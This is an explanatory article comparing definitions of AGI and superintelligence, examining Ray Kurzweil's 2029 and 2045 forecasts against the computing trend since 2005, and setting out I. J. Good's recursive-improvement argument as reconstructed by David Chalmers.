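# Are artificial general intelligence and superintelligence distinct stages? Kurzweil's timeline and the recursive-improvement accounts

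## What AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is an AI system far more capable than humans across virtually all of them. Writers on the future of AI usually present the two as stages, in which researchers first build a machine that can do roughly what a person can, and a machine that no person can match appears weeks or decades later.

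Writers disagree about whether this sequence reflects a real division. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil extrapolates a long trend in computing to give each stage a date. Another tradition, which goes back to the 1960s, treats human-level AI as the cause of superintelligence, since a machine as good as its designers could take over their work. Some writers see a continuum with no break at the human level. Others expect AI to surpass people at some tasks so long before it matches them at others that there will never be a human-level stage. Still others regard both stages as convenient labels. Part of the disagreement is about how AI progress works, and a good part is about terminology, because two people who use the term "AGI" may mean very different machines.

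### Where the terms came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument starts with a machine that already surpasses the cleverest person and includes no human-level stage.

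Later writers have named the parts of this argument. Recursive improvement is a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability that such a loop would drive. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people describe it by its speed, as in "fast takeoff". Writers on takeoff often measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A data centre that switches to algorithms twice as efficient doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

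History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the Singularity to the same paper, though the word came into wide use later. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularize the word with a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity". He used it for the point at which minds greater than human exist and people can no longer predict what happens next. Kurzweil uses it for the merging of human and machine intelligence, which he dates to 2045.

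In mathematics, a singularity is the finite date at which a formula for hyperbolic growth reaches infinity. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and never reaches infinity, whereas in hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the quantity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, credits Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement, in 1985. It adds that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any very rapid takeoff, even if the growth never becomes infinite. A claim that the Singularity is near may therefore be about a growth curve or about human biology, and evidence for one does not support the other.

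*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technologies by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists in a looser sense, for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, reject Gubrud's comparison with the brain because the networks behind today's language models succeed without learning as humans do. They also find Legg and Goertzel's wording ambiguous about which tasks and which people it covers, two questions that recur in later definitions.

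The present use of "superintelligence" comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it the title of his 2014 book. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, quotes his definition: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Good had earlier used the cleverest individual as the point of comparison, but Bostrom's "humans" could mean average people, the best people, or people working together, and later authors have read it in each of these ways.

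### Definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is from OpenAI's Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that it is based on performance rather than inner workings, and that economic value offers a possible yardstick. But they object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. They also object that a system earns money only after somebody deploys it, so a law or a company's caution could keep a fully capable machine from counting as AGI.

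OpenAI's wording has varied. An older page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or economics. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes about both AGI and superintelligence without defining either.

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. Its two columns, narrow and general, describe the range of tasks the system does that well. The researchers took the idea from the standard levels of driving automation, which let regulators and carmakers discuss partial progress towards a self-driving car. The examples below are their own approximate placements from the 2023 paper and its 2024 revision.

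| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow example | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Human workers reached through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Competent AGI: none yet |
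| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: none yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | Virtuoso AGI: none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Artificial superintelligence: none yet |

A system's rating in the general column is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may well be superhuman at a few things. Morris and colleagues judged that in September 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays at the Competent level but were still Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall. A general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. The ability to do physical tasks adds to its generality but isn't required.

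Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks their grid covers or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess that the share will be very high and probably short of 100 percent. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to the grid's two grades of generality and proposed five. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the grid, finds that existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. To start addressing these gaps, it offers a taxonomy of the abilities an AGI would have to match.

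Even unfinished, the grid is useful for comparing other definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition at Competent and the one in OpenAI's Charter at Virtuoso. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, a view Morris and colleagues place at Emerging. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects sample definitions, including one that reserves AGI for a machine better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills, which is superintelligence on the grid. The term "AGI" has therefore been used for levels ranging from 1 to 5.

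In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for this by adapting the test batteries psychologists give to people, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities based on a century of statistical work on test scores. Their test covers ten domains, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, each worth 10 percent of an "AGI score". OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

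Such a profile, far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, is called jagged capability. It makes any total score hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90 percent but no long-term memory would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They weight the components equally but concede that other weights could be reasonable.

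This definition compares AI with an unusually specific, though somewhat idealised, human. A full score represents someone who has mastered every tested domain, which is more than a college degree certifies. Hendrycks and colleagues expressly exclude the pooled knowledge of all educated people as a standard because it would be superhuman. They also reject profit as a criterion. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the iPhone generated billions without being generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not state whether a system may rely on a person's prompts or must perform well unaided.

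### Definitions of superintelligence

Bostrom's definition is still the common one, and Hendrycks and colleagues adopt it for their glossary. The wording became politically important in October 2025, when a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence, in a paragraph of context above the demand, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

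The institute's press release, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, now dated March 2026, sets a lower bar for superintelligence than the statement does. It requires only that a machine outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and it omits the word "significantly". A machine that beat everybody at three-fifths of cognitive tasks and lost at the rest would be superintelligent under the release's definition but not under the statement's. The difference matters in a text that asks governments for a ban.

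Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, has a more careful scheme in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks "human level" is a poor standard because people differ enormously in their ability at any kind of mental work, and because an AI at the human level in one dimension of intelligence will be far above it in another and below it in a third. He therefore grades general-purpose systems by what they can do. Human-competitive systems perform at an average human level, and expert-competitive systems perform at expert level with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and superintelligence outperforms collective human expertise.

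Genewein and colleagues also compare superintelligence with groups. They define AGI as a system with roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that exceeds the best that a large, well-coordinated body of experts could achieve in virtually every domain of human activity. They base both definitions on the Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical measure of intelligence, and treat AGI and ASI as regions of that scale with no exact borders.

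| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | By what margin | With what time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far better | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Charter: AGI | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Any | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | The median adult who has the skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Equal or better | Left open |
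| Morris and colleagues: ASI | Every human | A wide range of cognitive tasks, perhaps some that no human can do | Any | Left open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Equal or better | Not stated |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | "Humans", unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better | Not stated |
| Aguirre: full AGI | Top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Equal or better | Not stated |
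| Aguirre: superintelligence | Collective human expertise | All domains | Far better | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute's Statement: superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues: AGI | The median person today | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Ten years, with the technology of 2010 |

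Some of the definitions in the table agree less than they appear to. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues because both are set at a median, but the medians are of different populations. Morris and colleagues compare performance on a task only with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so their standard for programming is the median programmer. Genewein and colleagues use the median person, who cannot program. The difference hardly matters for literacy or everyday reasoning, but on any specialised task a machine could match the median person and still be far below the median practitioner.

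### How the definitions set the size of the gap

How long AI will take to get from AGI to superintelligence depends on how both terms are defined, and definitions of each differ.

Aguirre's definitions of full AGI and superintelligence are close together. A machine that meets his definition of full AGI already matches or beats the best individual human at essentially every cognitive task. He acknowledges that no human has this type of intelligence, and that a large collection of top experts would have it if they could be combined. Comparisons with individual people therefore do little to separate full AGI from superintelligence. Aguirre requires superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise, whether in generality, quality or speed. As a rough minimum, he describes many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory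 and excellent coordination.

Much of that minimum depends on hardware. Full AGI is software, and Aguirre notes that its owner could copy it, along with everything it has learned, and speed it up by adding computing power. The rest is the step from "at or above" the top expert to "much more capable", which he doesn't quantify. So he defines two stages, and his superintelligence can extend far above the minimum. But the gap between full AGI and the least capable superintelligence looks small, and someone with enough chips might close most of it quickly.

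Genewein and colleagues set the thresholds for AGI and ASI much further apart. Their AGI performs like a median person, while their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They compare such a group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 expert-years over the decade, and the ASI would have about one year to surpass that. An AGI working at an ordinary human pace would contribute one median person-year in the same period. By this count, the gap is at least a factor of 100,000 in the amount of work, before accounting for quality.

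The count is crude because research labour does not simply add up. 100,000 median people would not produce what 10,000 experts produce, so running more copies of the first AGI would not close this gap, though it might close Aguirre's. Still, the gaps differ enough in scale to change what a forecast means. "Superintelligence within a year of AGI" is a fairly modest prediction under Aguirre's definitions and a drastic one under those in *From AGI to ASI*. Two forecasters using different definitions could therefore disagree about that prediction while expecting the same machines.

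The distance between AGI and superintelligence also depends on the definition of AGI in the grid of Morris and colleagues. AGI as defined in OpenAI's Charter starts at Virtuoso, one level below superintelligence, while AGI as Legg defines it starts at Competent, three levels below.

### Why a human standard moves

All these definitions compare machines with people, and what people can do depends on their tools. An accountant does better with a spreadsheet than with a paper ledger. Genewein and colleagues point out that education and textbooks also improve performance, so the human threshold rises as technology and culture advance, even if people's innate ability stays the same.

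If superintelligence means reliably outperforming human experts, the definition has to limit the experts' time and tools. Without limits, they could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem, so no machine could reliably beat them and superintelligence would be impossible by definition. Genewein and colleagues therefore give the experts ten years and only the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. That is two years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network they use as their baseline for measuring algorithmic progress. They judge that the experts couldn't build a superintelligence within these limits.

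Morris and colleagues lean towards letting the human standard change as people's tools change, at least for some tasks. They leave open whether the humans in a test may use tools, including AI tools, and give the example of a self-driving car. Comparing the car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would do little to show whether it is safe enough, because real drivers have them.

A frozen standard gives a stable answer, but a machine could meet it and still lose to people alive at the time, who have better tools than anyone had in 2010. A moving standard stays relevant because it takes those tools into account, but it gets harder to meet as they improve. AGI would itself become one of those tools, so its arrival would make superintelligence harder to reach, because a system would then have to outperform humans who use AGI.

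Genewein and colleagues considered a more extreme definition, under which a system would count as ASI when it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans, so that people have nothing left to add. They set it aside partly because the bar might be much higher if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superhuman range. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken belief that people would have no role left. People would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile, even if they could no longer improve its performance.

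### A system at expert level in everything

Suppose a machine performs as well as a human expert across a very broad set of tasks and no better at any of them. These definitions would classify it differently. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence between their AGI and their ASI, but they do not name it. In Aguirre's scheme it is full AGI if the experts are the top ones and the machine works without supervision, and otherwise an expert-competitive system. On the grid it is an Expert AGI or a Virtuoso AGI. Under the October 2025 statement it would not be superintelligence, because it does not outperform all humans at anything.

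Bostrom's definition could include or exclude a machine that only matches human specialists in their own fields. Such a machine greatly exceeds an ordinary person's performance in nearly every field, since most people know little about subjects like cardiology or contract law, but it only equals a cardiologist at cardiology. The argument for calling it superintelligent is its breadth. No human has ever been an expert in everything, and a mind that was could connect fields whose specialists seldom meet. The argument against is that Good's wording requires the machine to far surpass the cleverest person, and this one doesn't surpass any specialist in their own field.

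An AGI would be able to do AI research. This ability matters more for recursive improvement than its other abilities, and AI might not gain them all at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and they list it among the kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI. AISafety.info uses "seed AI" for a system good enough at AI programming to start recursive improvement, and notes that such a system might not yet qualify as AGI.

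## Kurzweil's view: two dates read from a computing trend

Kurzweil expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045. He published the first date in 1999 and the second in 2005, and has kept to both. He bases them mainly on the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, which has grown for more than a century. His forecast is unusually easy to check because it extends a measured trend, while other writers on the two stages tend to argue from what AI systems can do or how AI might speed up research.

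### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, he argues, each stage provides the tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each better computer makes the next one easier to build, and computing power grows exponentially. He adds a second feedback loop, in which companies spend more on improving computing as it gets cheaper, so the growth rate itself rises.

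Every method of building computers eventually reaches a limit, and Kurzweil argues that engineers then switch to a new one. He calls this change a paradigm shift. He counts five paradigms since the US census of 1890: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the integrated circuit. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 without interrupting the growth of computing.

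His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how many instructions per second each delivered for $1,000. The scale is logarithmic, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the line bends upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth, and in his 2005 book he derives it from a set of growth equations.

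In a set of questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is predictable from the laws of thermodynamics. Similarly, he doesn't claim to predict individual inventions. He also thinks people underestimate exponential trends because any short stretch of one looks straight. His example is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years.

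Kurzweil extends the law beyond computers. He plots the time between major events in the history of life and technology, from the two billion years between the first life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web, and finds steady acceleration. This is weaker evidence than the computing graph, because people who list important events remember recent ones in more detail. His dates for AI don't depend on this wider pattern, but they do depend on engineers finding a new paradigm each time an old one runs out. Four successful changes support that expectation, but they can't show that the next paradigm will be ready on time.

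### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, forecast that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by the end of that decade, and personal computers by the end of the next. He based this on his estimate that about 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) would be enough to reproduce what every region of the brain does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ cps, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, 10² signals per second through each connection, and 10³ calculations per signal.

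The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives both figures and uses the lower one. The higher one would multiply the requirement by a thousand, which is about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. Even a large error in the requirement therefore moves an exponential forecast by relatively few years, as long as the doublings continue on schedule.

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough, and in 2005 he expected the software to come from neuroscience. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were doubling in size about as fast, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. They had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.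 Kurzweil concluded that they would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, in time for human-level AI by the end of the decade.

The doubtful step is going from data to understanding, because doubling a scanner's resolution doesn't double researchers' insight into how a brain region works. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil never compared the pace of software progress with that of hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

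Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the same step in a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarises. They thought human-level software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch, but that all three were unlikely by 2045. Neuroscience advances irregularly, and the brain turns out to be more complicated the more researchers learn about it. Copying a brain would require much of the same missing knowledge, since even a good scan doesn't show how the parts behave. They also argued that AI research was far from building an equivalent and wasn't improving exponentially.

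In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen didn't appear to have read the book. He wrote that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not answered the book's arguments. One of those arguments bears on complexity. Kurzweil held that models often get simpler at a higher level. The physics of a single transistor is complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. He expected brains to be similar, with a whole region simpler in design than one neuron.

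Neither side had a good measure of how fast understanding was growing, and AI Impacts considered the question open. Since then, much of the progress has come from building software from scratch. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil credits multilayered neural networks, which learn from examples. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, had described the idea to him in 1964, but it became practical only in the 2010s. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power a dollar could buy rose about 2.8-billion-fold.

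This history counts against Allen and Greaves's view that fast progress in AI research was unlikely, and it supports Kurzweil's belief that hardware determines the pace of AI progress. But AI did not develop as he forecast. Neural networks imitate the brain only roughly, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which he now cites as steps towards general intelligence, did not come from models of scanned brain regions. He has kept the date of 2029, but the main argument for it has changed.

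Kurzweil's criterion for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass by 2029. Alan Turing never specified how to run the test, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil says make it much harder than other versions. The bet makes his forecast possible to prove wrong, but it won't settle whether AGI exists under other definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, test ten cognitive domains separately, and judges could miss a weakness in one of them during a conversation.

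### Superintelligence without a date of its own

Kurzweil writes that by the time a machine passes the test, AI will "go far beyond the best humans in most fields". In 2024 he pointed out that the machine will have to hide some of its abilities, because a contestant who solved any mathematical problem instantly would obviously be a machine.

Kurzweil therefore predicts that AI will match people by 2029, greatly surpass them during the 2030s, and have merged with them by 2045. Only the first and last of these predictions have firm dates. The cover of his 2024 book describes the AI of the 2030s as "superintelligent". In the text, he tells readers that they are probably closer to the first superhuman AI than to the release of his 2012 book, which for someone reading in 2024 means before about 2036.

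On Bostrom's definition, Kurzweil's forecast puts superintelligence in the 2030s, perhaps very soon after a machine passes the Turing test, so the sixteen years between 2029 and 2045 are not his estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence. His 2045 date is for a change in people. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most higher thinking, to computers in the cloud. In 2005 he expected robots the size of blood cells to make such connections from inside the brain's capillaries. The machine part of each mind would then keep growing while the biological part stayed the same.

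Kurzweil's account also includes recursive improvement. In the 2005 questions and answers, he calls the arrival of human-level machines and their integration into human bodies "just the precursor" of the Singularity. The machines would then redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, until people without enhancements could no longer follow. But he doesn't use those cycles to calculate the date.

### How he arrived at 2045

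The calculation compares the computing power the world adds each year with the combined power of all human brains. Kurzweil multiplies 10¹⁶ cps per brain by 10¹⁰ people, a generous round figure for the population, and gets 10²⁶ cps for humanity.

Kurzweil estimates that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ cps, or about ten human brains' worth of computing power. The $10¹² (a trillion dollars) the world spends on computation each year would then buy a billion times as much, adding 10²⁶ cps a year, which equals the computing power of all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ cps, so the same spending would add a billion times the computing power of all human brains each year. Kurzweil calls this point the Singularity.

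Both points lie on the same curve, and Kurzweil chose between them by setting a threshold. He rejected the early 2030s because he thought adding one humanity's worth of computation a year would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. His range for those years went up to 10²⁹ cps, or a thousand humanities a year, but he did not count that as the Singularity either. AI Impacts objects that there is nothing special about a billion as a threshold. It might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but Kurzweil doesn't explain why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive enough.

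AI Impacts also finds smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares one year's production of hardware with the entire stock of brains, when he should compare the stocks of both. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years. He also lists advantages that machines have over brains, such as accuracy and running constantly at full capacity, but a few advantages don't make a machine better overall.

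The table below shows how much the date depends on the threshold and the speed of growth. It starts from one humanity a year in 2031 and keeps yearly spending at a trillion dollars. Computing power per dollar has to double about every five and a half months to get from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps between 2031 and 2045.

| Computing power added each year | Doubling every 5½ months, as 2045 requires | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months |
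|---|---|---|---|
| One humanity | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
| A thousand humanities | 2036 | 2041 | 2044 |
| A million humanities | 2040 | 2051 | 2058 |
| A billion humanities | 2045 | 2061 | 2071 |
| A trillion humanities | 2050 | 2071 | 2084 |

The Singularity would follow human-level AI by two years if the threshold were one humanity, and by about twenty-one if it were a trillion. The technology is the same in both cases, so the sixteen-year gap can't be evidence of a natural division between two stages.

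The 2045 date depends just as much on the speed of growth. In 2005 Kurzweil gave the current rate as one doubling a year and noted that this gives a billionfold gain in thirty years. At that constant rate, the Singularity would come in 2061. He reached 2045 by expecting the doublings to keep getting faster. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he makes the same adjustment for information technology in general, with a billionfold gain in 25 years instead of 30. Even on the fitted curve in his 2005 appendix, $1,000 doesn't buy 10²⁶ cps until around 2049, slightly later than his date.

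### What the trend has done since 2005

In 2024 Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings in some eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. Doubling every year would have increased it about 262,000-fold, more than twenty times as much. He had expected the rate to rise beyond one doubling a year.

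Kurzweil's own writing reflects the slower pace. Both books compare computers with evolution, which added about a cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years. In 2005 he contrasted this with a doubling of computing capacity roughly every year, and in 2024 with a doubling of computing power per dollar about every sixteen months.

The upward bend has also become hard to see. He describes the trend on the 2024 graph, which begins in 1939, as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Some of his other figures allow a rough check. He writes that a dollar now buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as it did in 1959. Excluding the gain since 2005, that is about 27 doublings in 46 years, or one every twenty months. Growth did speed up after 2005, to a doubling every sixteen months, but that is still far from a doubling every five and a half months.

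Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". Growth has continued, as he says, and anyone who assumed in 2005 that computing would grow by the same amount each year would have missed nearly all of it. But his 2005 schedule required growth to accelerate strongly. At sixteen months per doubling, the billionfold gain after the early 2030s takes forty years, so the last column of the table does not reach a billion humanities until 2071.

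### A smaller gain by the same date

Kurzweil has kept the date at 2045 but reduced the gain in intelligence he predicts for it. In 2005 he put it at a billion times all human intelligence. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. In an interview before the 2024 book, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, the figure was "many millions fold". The 2024 book gives the same figure for 2045 and predicts that machines will provide thousands of times the capacity of the biological brain in the 2030s.

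These numbers don't all measure the same thing. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he was talking about prices when he said that the computation a dollar buys had risen a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in the next 25 years. In a 2024 interview in the NZ Herald, he spoke of creating a machine "thousands of times — or millions of times — more powerful than the brain", but attached no date to that figure.

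The predictions for 2045 are easier to compare. The 2005 figure is the ratio of a year's production of computing power to that of all human brains, while the later figures are for the growth of people's own intelligence. If everybody shared the computers equally, the two measures would be equal, because a billion times the computing power of all human brains, divided among everyone alive, is a billion brains' worth for each person. On that assumption, going from a billion to "many millions" lowers the prediction by a factor of perhaps a hundred. The assumption may be wrong, since people might connect their minds to only a small part of the world's computers.

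The newer figures fit the slower trend quite well. Going from thousands of times the brain's capacity to millions takes about ten doublings. At sixteen months each, that is a little over thirteen years, roughly the time from the early 2030s to 2045. Whatever his reasons, Kurzweil has kept the date and lowered the threshold from a billion to millions. The rest of his argument didn't have to change, because it never required a billion specifically.

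### His record as a forecaster

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions and put his accuracy at 86 percent. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), some independent estimates have been much lower. A single percentage isn't very informative, because it weights easy and hard predictions equally, and a grader can often read a vague prediction as true.

Comparing his dated forecasts with his later books is more useful. His forecast for human-level AI has done well. When he published it in 1999, many observers thought machines would never pass the Turing test, and he reports in his 2024 book that forecasters have since moved close to his date. Other forecasts have slipped. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but in 2024 he wrote that transistors had not yet reached their physical limits. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, overcoming most major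 diseases and dramatically slowing ageing. In 2024 he expected a biotechnology revolution to cure diseases and extend healthy lives during the coming decade. He had also expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, to mature in the 2020s, but now expects this in the 2030s.

These delays matter more for 2045 than for 2029. Human-level AI needs only computers and software, but a merger also needs a safe way to connect machines to a very large number of brain cells. Kurzweil has long relied on nanotechnology for that, and his forecast for nanotechnology has already slipped by about a decade. When Kushner asked him in *When Humans & Machines Merge* whether he could be wrong about the Singularity, Kurzweil conceded that it might take "a few years longer".

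## The recursive view: human-level AI as the cause of superintelligence

Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 would give the same result even if no machine had passed the Turing test by then. On the recursive view, superintelligence depends on an earlier machine that can start the process of recursive improvement. Without that machine, progress would continue at the pace of human researchers. This view treats AGI and superintelligence as distinct stages because the first causes the second. The time between them depends on how effective recursive improvement is, regardless of the trend in computing over time.

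### Good's argument step by step

Good's 1965 argument takes only a few lines and leaves several steps for the reader to fill in. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing ones. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
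3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine can design a successor that improves on it by at least as large a margin as before. (This premise carries the conclusion.)
6. The machines do what they are able to do.
7. So machine intelligence rises far above human intelligence.

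Without the premise about margins, the argument shows only that a machine better than its designers can build something a little better than itself. If each machine were 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth successor would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers also considers gains that halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, in which case no successor would be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first machine. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is compatible with either outcome.

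Good (1962) described an explosion that starts with a less capable machine than the one in his 1965 paper, a machine with the potential of a human genius. He guessed that after building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, engineers could build one equal to a baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People would then educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

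### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three stages leading to superintelligence. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His premises are that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, which he considers conservative.

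In a reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, he defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a looser formulation, in which accelerating growth in some quantity leads to a discontinuity in human history. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines would fit that formulation too.

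The premise that people will build AI assumes that engineers can reproduce human intelligence. Chalmers gives two reasons for this. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside the question of whether such a machine would be conscious.

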